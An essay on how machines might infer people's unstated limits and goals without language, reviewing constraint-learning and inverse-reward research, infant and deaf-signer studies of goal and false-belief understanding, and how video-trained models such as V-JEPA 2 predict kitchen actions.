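*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) works out what an observer can know for certain about a forbidden area. In one example, the forbidden squares form a U shape on a grid of 25 squares. Of about 33.5 million possible forbidden areas, four demonstrated paths rule out all but 256, and considering the shorter paths that the demonstrators did not take leaves three. No further demonstration can decide among those three, because no shortcut passes through just one of the two squares still in doubt. The paper also proves that an observer can be certain only about the outer rim of a forbidden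 area, to a depth of one step. Any shortcut through the middle also crosses the rim, so the demonstrators might be avoiding only the rim.

Film of people walking around a flower bed doesn't show whether they would mind a drone landing in it, though this hardly matters for a walker.

Watching people do a variety of tasks makes their unstated limits easier to infer. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out that you would be surprised if a friend you asked to make toast or clean the dishes broke your plates. Their method infers one rule that accounts for what people avoid in every task. A part of the kitchen that nobody visits while making toast may look forbidden until somebody goes there to wash up.

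Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which demonstrations would identify the true rule. It requires as many different expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, and each expert must go right up to the limit. Even the corridor, with seven positions and two directions, would need 14 policies. The researchers consider recovering the exact rule a distraction on realistic problems, and aim instead for a robot that does its task at least as well as the expert and nearly as safely. That is sensible for a robot doing the expert's job, but gives less reassurance about a robot doing something new.

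More recent research tries to learn more from each demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) has the program choose where the next demonstrations start and end, to learn as much as possible about the rule. In the corridor example, that would mean moving the kettle until the cat lay in the way. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrators with different goals to separate rules that everyone obeys from individual preferences.

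*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers unstated rules using only demonstrations that obey them. Its program learns from the demonstrations how actions change the situation, then slightly alters the recorded actions and simulates the results. If an altered version would have earned a higher reward than the expert did, the program treats it as forbidden, since the expert would otherwise have done it. In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas it inferred overlapped with the real ones by an average of 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. The next-best method scored 0.425, even though its training data also included runs that might have broken the rules.

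The improvement is large, but the program searches for limits only near paths that an expert took. The main version must also be given the expert's reward function, which means somebody must already have solved the problem in premise 1.

### Evidence in an unbroken vase

A robot can sometimes infer a limit without seeing anyone act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a woman named Alice who sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is still standing even though Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she has been taking care not to knock it over. Their method formalizes this as follows:

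p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past that ends in s₀ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state of the room when the robot arrives, θ is the list of weights in Alice's reward function, and the sum covers every series of actions that could have led to s₀. The method picks the weights that make s₀ most probable.

The numbers from the cat example also apply to a vase on the direct route, assuming that anyone who goes that way breaks it. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, it has a 0.17% chance of surviving three trips. If she assigns breaking it a penalty of 6, the chance is about 95%. If the robot knows that she made three trips, an intact vase favors the second account by 559 to 1, the same ratio as three detours seen on video.

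Shah and colleagues add the inferred reward function to the one the robot was given, using a number to balance the two. They compared this method with simpler precautions, including a penalty for changing anything, in five small simulated worlds. In a room with a toy train running around a track, the robot with that penalty immediately broke the train, which stopped it from changing position. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences left both the train and the vase intact. It also inferred from two apples in a basket that she wanted more apples picked, which it could not have learned from any penalty on side effects.

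The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Finding it intact was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it left the vase alone, because she would have had to go around it from some possible starting points, though not from her actual one.

The programmers told the robot how each world worked and what to measure, including the number of broken vases. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced these hand-written descriptions with learned models that run a person's likely actions backward in time. Their program reproduced a skill in simulated robots from a single snapshot of it. This shows that the idea doesn't depend on hand-built measurements, although a snapshot of a moving body is much simpler than a kitchen.

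### A reward function written for a house without a cat

A designer who writes a reward function for a robot can forget the cat as easily as someone who asks for a drink. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot treat what she wrote as evidence about what she wants, and only for the settings she had in mind. They model the designer like this:

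P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(τ)])

Her true weights are w*, the weights she wrote down are w̃, and the setting she had in mind is M̃. φ(τ) lists the features of a path, and E averages over the paths the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. The formula means that she probably wrote weights that would lead to good results in M̃, by her own standards. Bayes' rule then uses w̃ to give a probability for each possible w*.

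If she was picturing a house without a cat, a penalty of 0 for disturbing a cat and a penalty of 6 would have led to the same behavior there. Both explain her formula equally well, so the robot should keep both possibilities open. Inverse reward design reveals that her formula provides no information about cats. That doesn't reveal her limit, but it is better than reading the missing term as a zero.

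In the main experiment, the designer tested her reward function on a simulated map of dirt, grass and a target, and the robot then had to cross maps that were 5% lava. A robot that followed the function literally often drove through the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design, and planned for the worst of the reward functions it still considered possible, largely avoided it. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked much less well when the robot first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target, because it then classified some lava as target.

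The method counts as language-free because a reward function is a set of numbers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends it to reward functions that a designer writes separately for several settings. Each added setting narrows down what the designer might want, but only regarding things that appear in at least one setting.

### Mistaking "could not" for "would not"

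All three methods depend on a list of what the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make that list explicit by treating every kind of evidence about preferences as a choice from a set of options. If a paved path and an unworn carpet both lead to the goal, people have presumably chosen not to walk on the carpet. But if somebody laid the carpet this morning, we can't infer their preferences from its condition.

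Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the list is wrong. In their example, a shop sells an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer bag with more peanuts in it. A shopper notices only the flashy bag and buys it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The error enters through the set *C* in this formula:

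P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β · r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β · r_θ(c′))

Here *c* is what she chose, r_θ is the reward under the weights θ, and the sum covers every option c′ that the robot assumes was in *C*. In the corridor, a baby gate that the camera can't see might block the direct route. If so, the woman's three detours reveal nothing about the cat, but the observer will still count them as 559-to-1 evidence.

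Freedman and colleagues used simulated people in four grid worlds containing lava to measure the damage from an incorrect list. Regret is the true reward the robot would have earned with the correct list minus the true reward it earned, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| The robot's list compared with the person's real options | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
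|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

On average, the mistakes did little harm except in the last row, where regret reached 24.7 in one run. In one such case, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the slightly better one. The robot's list of her options left out the worse route and included several better ones. Her choice therefore looked like the worst available, and the robot inferred that she wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

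Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of a long list, which makes this reversal less likely. That is reasonable if people might have had the extra options, but it would work badly if a designer filled the list with the robot's own abilities. If a robot could fly to the kettle at a cost of 1, and assumed that the woman could too, it would treat each ordinary walk as evidence of about 19 to 1 that she objects to flying.

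The gym booking system shows how hard it can be to tell what people's options were. If thousands of customers knew that they could cancel each other's reservations and left strangers' bookings alone, their restraint is good evidence of a limit. If nobody had noticed the flaw, it is no evidence at all, and the booking records would look the same either way. (A reservation is also something that exists largely through language, which is a separate difficulty for a system that has learned without it.)

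### Means that no person has had

So premise 2 is roughly true of the limits people run up against in daily life, but it is much less reliable when a machine can do things no person could. Shah and colleagues, who proposed the inference from the vase, give the example of oxygen. People want the atmosphere to contain it, but they didn't put it there and have never had to avoid removing it. A woman who only wants tea takes the same route to the kettle as one who would also hate to lose the oxygen. Each trip is equally likely either way, so an observer who began with a 1% prior that she cares about the oxygen would still be at 1% after a million trips. Shah and colleagues note that this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

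The best reply is that people's limits are related, so behavior in familiar situations can reveal limits that apply in new ones. For example, people leave smoky rooms and open windows when the air is stale. A machine that inferred from this that people hate to struggle for breath would have a reason not to remove oxygen from the air, even if it had never seen anyone avoid that, as long as it could predict how doing so would affect them.

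Probability theory gives this reply some support. A film might show the woman stepping around a sleeping cat, closing a door softly while a baby naps, lowering her voice near a dozing guest and turning down the radio at night. Four unrelated rules could explain this, or the single rule that she doesn't like to disturb sleepers. If each rule has a prior of 1% and the four are independent, the prior for all four together is one in 100 million. The single rule is therefore a million times more probable at the start, and it fits the film equally well. It would also apply to a noise that only a machine could make.

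Other general rules fit the same film. She may want to let others sleep, or to avoid a scolding or, in the cat's case, a scratch. For a person, these motives usually lead to the same behavior. They lead to different behavior in a machine that can't be scratched and can disturb people without anyone finding out who did it. Kim and colleagues concede that when two rules differ only in situations the expert never encounters, it isn't clear how to choose between them. More film of the same kind will not help, so the choice depends on the prior. A machine whose prior favors rules about what happens to others will generalize well, but that preference has to come from somewhere other than the film.

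Everyday behavior can also suggest a permission that people would not grant. Hardly anyone minds if a neighbor sees them leave the house, but many people would object if a machine recorded every departure on the street for ten years and worked out who was ill, out of work or having an affair. They would object to the scale of the recording. A machine that generalized from film of them walking past one another's windows would confidently and wrongly infer that they didn't mind. In some cases there may not yet be a limit to infer, because people form a view only once someone describes the new possibility to them.

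The reply about everyday care is therefore strongest when a new method causes a familiar harm, such as pain, breakage or suffocation, and much weaker when people would mind the novelty itself.

### What caution can repair

Behavior will leave some limits unknown, so a machine could try to act safely without knowing them. The simplest way is to weigh each possible harm by its probability. A robot facing the same two routes and the same trade-off as the woman should take the detour once it estimates more than a one-in-three chance that she minds disturbing the cat. If its estimate starts at 1%, seeing her take the detour once raises it to 8%, and seeing it twice raises it to 41%. The robot would therefore disturb the cat on the first two mornings and go around it from the third.

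A robot that plans for the worst case would go around the cat from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept their robot out of the lava this way, but they acknowledge that it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also requires a baseline to compare outcomes with. If the baseline is staying where it is, the robot will tend to stay put whenever it is unsure. In their tests, the best baseline was the outcomes the designer had originally planned for, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

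Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, offer a form of caution with a proof behind it. If several people have behaved acceptably, then so does any mixture of what they did:

f(π) = Σ λᵢ · f(πᵢ), where each λᵢ ≥ 0 and they add up to 1

Here f(πᵢ) lists the average features of one person's behavior, such as speed and distance from other cars, and λᵢ is that person's share of the mixture. The robot may adopt any policy π whose features match such a mixture. This doesn't require knowing what the demonstrators were trying to do, and in a driving simulation the learned limits carried over safely to new tasks. Lindner and colleagues proved that the permitted set can't be larger without further assumptions, because for any policy outside it, some set of limits fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

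The proof makes the case against premise 2 precise. Judging from the record alone, any new behavior outside the mixtures might be forbidden. Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to mixtures of old behavior may do very badly at a new task. A machine with abilities that no person has had would have to leave most of them unused, and few owners would accept that.

This caution also can't guard against a harm that the machine doesn't measure. Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the proof depends on the list of features. If the features count paces and cats but not oxygen, the method can't distinguish a trip that uses up the oxygen from an ordinary one, and will allow it. Worst-case planning has the same gap, because it protects only against reward functions included in the robot's hypotheses.

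Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. A robot without language could do something similar by rolling slowly toward the cat and watching whether the woman objects. This works only for harms that she can see coming and that the robot can stop in time, and only if the robot recognizes that there is something to ask about.

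## What infants and animals understand of goals without language

Film may hold evidence of what people want, but a system trained on perception alone would still have to pick it up, which is premise 3. Babies are the most encouraging precedent for this, because they seem to grasp what people are after long before they can talk. Researchers can't ask babies what they understand, so they mostly time how long babies look at things. Babies get bored when they see the same thing repeatedly, and they usually look longer at something unexpected.

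### Reaching, detours and effort

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants of 6 and 9 months a person who repeatedly reached for the same one of two toys, such as a bear rather than a ball. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the person reached either along a new path for the bear or along the old path for the ball. The infants looked longer when the person reached for the ball, which suggests that they had registered which toy the person was after and not only the movement of the arm. When a rod touched the toy instead of a hand, 9-month-olds did not show this pattern.

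Predicting what someone will do seems to be harder. Cannon and Woodward reported in 2012 that infants look toward the object a person is reaching for before her hand gets there. But in later experiments with infants of 11 and 12 months, including a direct replication, they looked toward the place where the hand had gone before. Infants may therefore notice that an action was odd for someone with a particular goal without being able to predict that person's next action, which a robot would need to do to help people.

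In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues tested whether infants expect others to act efficiently. They showed 12-month-olds a small circle jumping over a wall to reach a larger circle. After the wall was removed, the infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new. Liu and colleagues (2022) note that many control conditions support this finding, and *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) reports a similar expectation at half that age. Inverse planning also assumes that agents act efficiently.

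Infants also seem to judge how much someone wants a goal by how much effort she will make to reach it. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants a cartoon character that could visit two others. The character jumped a low wall to reach the first but turned back from a medium one. It jumped the medium wall to reach the second but turned back from a tall one, which implied that it valued the second visit more. Finally, the character stood between the two on level ground and chose one. Two further experiments replaced the walls with ramps and gaps.

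| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when it chose the one it had worked less for | Looking time when it chose the one it had worked more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

In all three, the infants looked longer at the choice that didn't fit. The character had approached both targets equally often and for equally long, and no single visible feature, such as jump height or path length, explains all three results. A computer model that weighed cost against reward could explain these results and those of earlier infant studies, but models that used only cost or only reward could not.

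The differences are only a few seconds, though, and infants varied a lot. Liu and colleagues did not predict which choice would hold infants' attention longer in the first experiment, but they did in the other two. They also tested only physical effort, so we can't tell from these experiments whether infants weigh risk or mental effort the same way.

Young infants are worse at inferring goals when one action is a means to another. If someone opens a box with a toy inside, toddlers and older infants infer that she wants the toy, but younger infants do not (Woo, 2023, *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*). Most actions in a kitchen have this structure, such as opening a fridge to take out food.

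### Finishing what someone else started

An observer who understands goals should recognize a person's goal even when the person fails to reach it. In a 1995 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, such as pull apart a small dumbbell. When given the dumbbell, they pulled it apart about as often as toddlers who had seen the adult succeed. Toddlers did so far less often after watching a mechanical device make the same slipping movements. In 2002, Huang, Heyes and Charman disputed the conclusion that the toddlers had inferred the adult's goal. They found that toddlers also completed many such acts after seeing the relevant parts of an object but no failed attempt, so some of Meltzoff's toddlers may have worked out what to do from the objects alone.

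In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 18-month-old toddlers in situations more like those a household robot would face. An adult dropped a clothespin while hanging up laundry and reached for it in vain, or walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. All but two of the toddlers helped at least once, usually within seconds and for no reward. They were much less likely to fetch a clothespin that the adult had thrown down on purpose, so they weren't just tidying up.

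Three young, human-raised chimpanzees also fetched things the adult couldn't reach, but they didn't reliably help with the other problems. An outstretched arm points at what the person wants, while in the cabinet problem the helper has to work out that the magazines belong inside. Chimpanzees can recognize some intentions even when they don't help. In 2004, Call and colleagues found that chimpanzees waited more patiently for a person who fumbled a grape than for one who held it back.

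Knowing what someone wants also does not always lead to helping her get it. Toddlers at 14 months can recognize which of two objects a person is reaching for but still fail to help her appropriately when both are out of reach.

The evidence that babies favor those who help is now in serious doubt. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character struggling up a hill, either helped by a second character that pushed it up or hindered by a third that pushed it down. When the infants then chose between the helper and the hinderer, 26 of 28 reached for the helper. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports a replication by 37 laboratories on five continents, which tested 1,018 infants and kept 567 in the analysis. Only 49.34% preferred the helper, about what would be expected by chance. Babies could understand who helped without preferring the helper, so the result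 doesn't count against goal understanding, but it does remove a reason to think that babies who understand goals also favor those who help.

### When someone is mistaken

To make sense of the woman at the empty shelf, an observer has to understand false belief. Psychologists test this with stories such as one in which Sally puts a marble away and leaves the room, and Anne moves it before Sally comes back. Children who understand false belief say that Sally will look where she left it, and most hearing children start giving this answer at around four or five.

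Deaf children often pass false-belief tests much later than hearing children. More than nine in ten have hearing parents, few of whom become fluent signers, so many spend their early years watching people with little access to language. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews an experiment by Peterson and Siegal that used three false-belief tests. At the age of nine, deaf children who had learned to sign late passed an average of 1.4 tests, while hearing children half their age passed 2.5. Deaf children with a signer at home passed 2.7, so deafness itself isn't the cause of the delay.

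*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes similar delays on tests that use hardly any words, which suggests that the late signers didn't simply misunderstand the questions. The children's scores depended on their vocabulary and on how well they understood sentences like "She thinks the marble is in the basket", in which a true sentence contains a false one.

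Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language after a school brought them together in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) studied adults who had learned an early form of the language as children. Scientific American described the test as a series of pictures in which one boy moves a toy while another is out of the room. These adults used few signs for mental states and failed the test, despite a lifetime among other people. Over the next two years, those whose language developed also got better at understanding false beliefs.

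The closest human case to an observer without language is a *homesigner*, a deaf person who has never learned a shared language and communicates through their own gestures. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four homesigners aged 26 to 35. All four could report what someone across the table saw, and they understood that a newcomer might like a different sticker from the one they had chosen themselves.

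The four participants then chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies. All of them picked the plate of four, discovered that its cookies were ceramic fakes, and switched to the plate of two. When a newcomer arrived, they earned money by predicting which plate he would pick. All four participants predicted the plate of two, as if he already knew about the fakes. A second test used a matchbox with a key inside.

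| Group | Predicted the newcomer's mistake about the cookies | About the matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First generation of Nicaraguan signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The sample of four homesigners is tiny. If each had the same 50% chance of passing the cookie test as the Spanish speakers, all four would still fail one time in 16. Some of the speakers failed too, which suggests that language isn't enough and that schooling may matter. But experience alone seems to help little, since five of the six signers had taken the same test ten years earlier and had not improved.

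A person might track beliefs without being able to make an explicit prediction, and The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* points out that nobody had tested the Nicaraguan adults for this by tracking their eyes. Researchers have done so with deaf toddlers, in an experiment that Meristo and Surian review. Deaf and hearing children of about two watched a cat chase a mouse through a forked tunnel. When the cat knew where the mouse was, eight of ten toddlers in each group looked first at the correct exit. When the mouse had moved to a new hiding place without the cat seeing, all ten hearing toddlers looked first at the exit where the cat would wrongly expect it. None of the deaf toddlers did, so they understood what the cat wanted but not that it could be mistaken about where the mouse was.

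That is a striking difference for such small groups, but the method is disputed. It comes from a 2007 experiment by Southgate and colleagues, in which two-year-olds seemed to anticipate where a mistaken person would search. Several later attempts to get similar results have failed, and Lavelle (2023) describes a large joint effort to repeat the original experiment. The same doubt applies to the best evidence from animals. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues reported in 2016 that apes looked toward the place where a mistaken person would search, which would mean that they track beliefs without language.

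Brain scans of adults suggest that the brain's language regions don't handle reasoning about other people's thoughts, which seems at first to contradict the findings on deafness. Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022) scanned 151 people for *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*. These regions responded more to stories about false beliefs than to other stories, but largely because the wording differed, and they showed no such effect in a task without words. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, activity in a separate network tracked characters' thoughts in both silent films and spoken stories.

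The two sets of findings are consistent if people need language to acquire the ability but not to use it. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* is some evidence against this. It found that 14 people losing their grammar to a brain disease did worse than healthy people on silent false-belief videos, and that patients with worse grammar got lower scores. But the disease can also damage other abilities, and the patients' scores also depended on their attention and working memory.

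How this applies to machines depends on what language does for children. Meristo and Surian distinguish several possibilities. Conversation may give children practice at keeping track of what others know, and a machine might get that practice from enough video. Children may instead acquire the concept of a belief through conversation, and video might never supply that concept. The food-truck program worked without text, but its programmers had supplied the possible beliefs.

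### A promise and a will on silent film

The goals in these experiments are visible in people's movements. Someone reaches, climbs, carries or fetches, and the scene looks different once she has succeeded. Other goals have no distinctive appearance because they depend on what the philosopher John Searle called institutional facts, which exist only because people accept that one thing counts as another. For example, a signed sheet of paper counts as a will, and certain words count as a promise.

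Suppose the woman from the corridor has promised to water a neighbor's plants while he is away. A silent film shows them talking at his door, then shows her crossing the street with a watering can every evening for a week, once in heavy rain. An observer who reasons as in the jumping cartoon should infer that the watering is worth more to her than staying dry. That is correct, but the film doesn't show why. She may be fond of the plants or of the neighbor, or she may be keeping her promise.

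These explanations predict different behavior if he returns early and waves her away. She would stop if she had only been keeping a promise, but would want to continue if she loved plants. An observer could learn a fair part of what a promise is from thousands of such episodes, by seeing that people who have talked at a door sometimes do tiresome things for each other afterwards, and that there is trouble if they don't.

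Unless it learned to lip-read, however, the observer couldn't tell whether she had promised to water his plants or feed his fish. It would find out when she picked up the watering can, but a robot meant to remind her would need to know sooner. If she had promised not to tell his wife about the party, the observer might never see any evidence of the promise.

The goal of someone contesting a will is even harder to infer from video. A man whose father has died visits an office, signs some papers, sits in a large room while people in robes talk, and a year later receives the keys to a house. He might do almost the same things in a divorce, or contest the will mostly by email. His immediate aim is for the court to declare the will void, which wouldn't change how the document looks.

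An observer can tell from a person's effort that they value a goal, but not what the goal is. For example, an observer who had seen many legal disputes over houses could guess that a man in one wants the house. If he spends more on lawyers than the house is worth, the observer could also infer that he wants something else, but not whether he wants revenge on his sister or wants to honor what his father really intended.

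Likewise, only some unstated limits can be learned by watching. A robot could learn from silent film not to disturb a sleeping cat, since a disturbed cat is easy to see. A silent observer of the Australian gym could learn that people who get turned away at the door are upset, and perhaps that others try not to upset them. But when the assistant wronged the stranger, the only visible sign was a small change on a screen. To recognize the wrong, the observer would have to know that a line in a list gave the stranger a claim to a place.

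### What a baby has that a camera lacks

If a 10-month-old who can't speak grasps something about effort and value, that understanding can't depend on being able to speak. But hearing babies listen to people talk from birth, and 18-month-olds understand many words, so by the definition used for machines here, they don't count as learning without language. The deaf toddlers who followed the cat, the homesigners and the chimpanzees are clearer cases. Together they make a good case that some understanding of goals doesn't need language. They don't show whether watching is enough to gain that understanding, because they all did more than watch.

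Infants may also start with a good deal built in. Csibra and Gergely think that infants have a naive theory of rational action, by which they take a movement to be aimed at an outcome if it is the most efficient way to reach it. If so, a designer has to build in something similar or hope that training finds it. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, give some idea of how much a head start helps. On a version of Woodward's test, a network given tags marking which actors were animate soon made no mistakes, while one without the tags reached about 80% on the same small set of examples.

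Meristo and Surian also describe Ted Ruffman's rival theory, that infants first learn only statistical regularities in how people behave and come to understand minds later, partly with the help of language. A video model could plausibly learn such regularities too. But on this theory they amount to something like the woman's policy, so the model still wouldn't have learned what she wants.

Ten-month-olds can't jump over walls, but Liu, Ullman and colleagues suggest that infants may learn about effort from lifting their arms or keeping their balance. An observer who doesn't know how much effort a jump takes can't tell whether someone jumped because they badly wanted the goal or because the jump was easy for them. A video model has no bodily experience of effort, so it would have to estimate both the effort and the desire from the same video.

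Experience of the particular action seems less important. Liu (2021) discusses training with "sticky mittens", which let 3-month-olds pick up toys before they can grasp, and asks whether infants could gain the same insight into reaching without this training. Apparently they can, since Liu and colleagues (2019) found that 3-month-olds looked longer at an inefficient reach than at an efficient one, provided that the hand visibly changed the object when it touched it. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, also found that infants can infer the goal of a reach before they can reach themselves. These findings are the best support in infant research for learning by watching, although the infants already had three months of experience moving their own arms.

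Finally, babies want things, and people respond to them. When a baby reaches for a cup, somebody hands it to her or moves it away. Many times a day, she learns what happens when she does something different. A model trained on recorded video can't learn this way because it can't change what happens next. The homesigners had bodies, wants of their own and decades of family life, and they still didn't foresee the newcomer's mistake. A video model would have to do better without those advantages, although it can watch more people in a week than any of the homesigners will meet in a lifetime.

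## What video-trained models capture of people's aims

Video is easier to predict when you know the goals of the people in it. If a film shows the woman leaving her desk and then skips a few seconds, an observer who knows that she wants tea can guess that she will reappear beside the kettle. A model trained to fill such gaps would do better if it represented her goal. Premise 3 depends on whether training leads the model to represent goals or to find an easier way to fill the gaps.

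### Filling in the hidden parts of a video

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is a good test case because it is large and learned without text. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how it learns:

1. The training program cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, known as their representation.
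3. A second network, the predictor, takes those lists and the positions of the hidden blocks, and outputs a list for each hidden block.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, and its lists for the hidden blocks serve as the right answers.

Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce this error:

error = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here *y* is the whole clip, *x* is the clip with blocks missing, and Δ gives the positions of the missing blocks. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, Ē is the copy, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and the correct numbers. The error would fall to zero if the networks produced the same list for every video. To prevent this, the copy changes slowly, as a running average of the encoder's past settings, and training never adjusts the copy to reduce the error.

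A model that predicts pixels has to work on unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. V-JEPA 2 can leave such details out of its representation and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. It might also keep a person's goal, but it might leave the goal out if the goal makes little difference to what happens in the few seconds a training clip covers.

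The training set contains 22 million samples, with more than a million hours of video. It includes YouTube tutorials, general YouTube footage, short clips of people handling objects, and a million still photographs. The model receives only the frames, but Assran and colleagues influenced the selection by filtering the general YouTube footage for scenes resembling four collections of labeled action videos. One of these collections was the training portion of the kitchen dataset on which they later tested the model. They kept the test videos out.

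### Guessing the next action in a kitchen

The dataset, Epic-Kitchens-100, contains 100 hours of cooking in 45 kitchens, filmed from the cook's point of view. Annotators labeled each action with a verb and a noun, such as "open fridge", for a total of 3,568 different combinations. The model's task is to name an action from four seconds of video that end one second before the action starts.

V-JEPA 2 can't name anything, so Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a smaller network, called a probe, to turn its representations into verbs and nouns. The probe receives the encoder's output for the four seconds and the predictor's output for one second later, and makes five guesses. Its score, *mean-class recall-at-5*, is how often the right answer is among the five guesses, calculated separately for each kind of action and then averaged over all the kinds. Suppose the cook opens the fridge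 90 times and peels ginger 10 times, and the guesses include the right answer for 80% of the fridge openings and 20% of the peelings. The guesses include the right answer 74 times in 100, but the score is 50% because both kinds of action count equally, so a system can't score well just by guessing the most common actions.

V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7, compared with 27.6 for the best earlier system, which was built on a language model with eight times as many parameters. Five random guesses would score about 0.1. V-JEPA 2's score rose steadily with model size, from 32.7 for the smallest version. Many of its wrong guesses were sensible. For example, when a cook was about to wash the sink, the five guesses included turning on the water and rinsing the sponge, which the cook was already doing.

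Some of the ability to predict actions may come from the probe rather than V-JEPA 2. Training on the labels didn't change V-JEPA 2, but the probe has four layers and trained on thousands of labeled examples. It could have learned from them that someone holding a knife over an onion usually cuts it.

The video question-answering scores are even weaker evidence of what V-JEPA 2 learned from watching. Assran and colleagues report 84.0 on one set of questions, but only after attaching a language model and training the combination on 88.5 million pictures and videos paired with text. In a fairer comparison, they attached the same language model to each of four frozen vision models, and V-JEPA 2 had the highest average, 52.3 against 49.1 for the runner-up. Its representations are therefore useful for answering questions about video, but the language model may still have supplied many of the answers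 about people's aims.

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor with twice as many parameters and 142 million training images instead of one million. Its training also measures the error on the visible blocks, which makes the representation much more detailed. Its error in judging depth fell by about half, but its kitchen score rose only from 39.7 to 40.8. Better perception of the scene apparently did little to help it predict what the cook would do.

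The other result comes from a 2026 contest on the same dataset, in which entrants predicted actions in hidden test videos. Wang and Xu (2026), in *TAP-JEPA*, combined eight probes on top of V-JEPA 2.1 and came second with 27.91, behind the winner's 27.95. Both are far below the scores of around 40 on the public validation videos. The hidden videos may contain a harder mix of actions, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. InAViT, an older system trained specifically for this task, dropped much less, from 25.8 on the validation videos to 23.75 for a contest entry under its name. The lead over InAViT therefore shrank from about 14 points on the public videos to 4 on the hidden ones. The predictions did hold up for unfamiliar people, since Wang and Xu scored 30.93 on cooks who did not appear in the training data.

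Adding language to the training seems to help a little. *VL-JEPA* (2025) describes a related model that learns from video and text together. It scored 34.18, about 1.5 points more than a V-JEPA 2 model with an encoder of the same size, though the largest V-JEPA 2 still did better at predicting one second ahead. VL-JEPA had a clearer advantage at predicting further ahead. This hints that language helps with inferring goals, because longer-range predictions depend less on where the hands are now and more on what the cook is making. But VL-JEPA was also fine-tuned for this task, so the difference may not be due to language.

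### What a habit model would get wrong

In Wang and Xu's example of a successful prediction, a model predicts that a cook will open the fridge one second before she does. By then her hand is usually moving toward the handle, so a model can get this right without representing why she wants the fridge open. In their example of a failure, the model identifies the right object, an onion, but predicts that the cook will take it when she is about to cut it.

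Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, offer more direct evidence that such models learn about movement. They trained a small network to infer a simulated robot arm's actions from the frozen representations of several models, and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average action, the video-trained V-JEPA 2 scored 0.40 and Web-DINO, which learned from still images, scored −0.01. When the researchers fine-tuned the two models on recorded actions, the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.16. Training on video therefore teaches a model something about actions that training on still images does not. But the actions were shifts and turns of the arm, and the researchers didn't test whether the models captured what the arm was moving toward.

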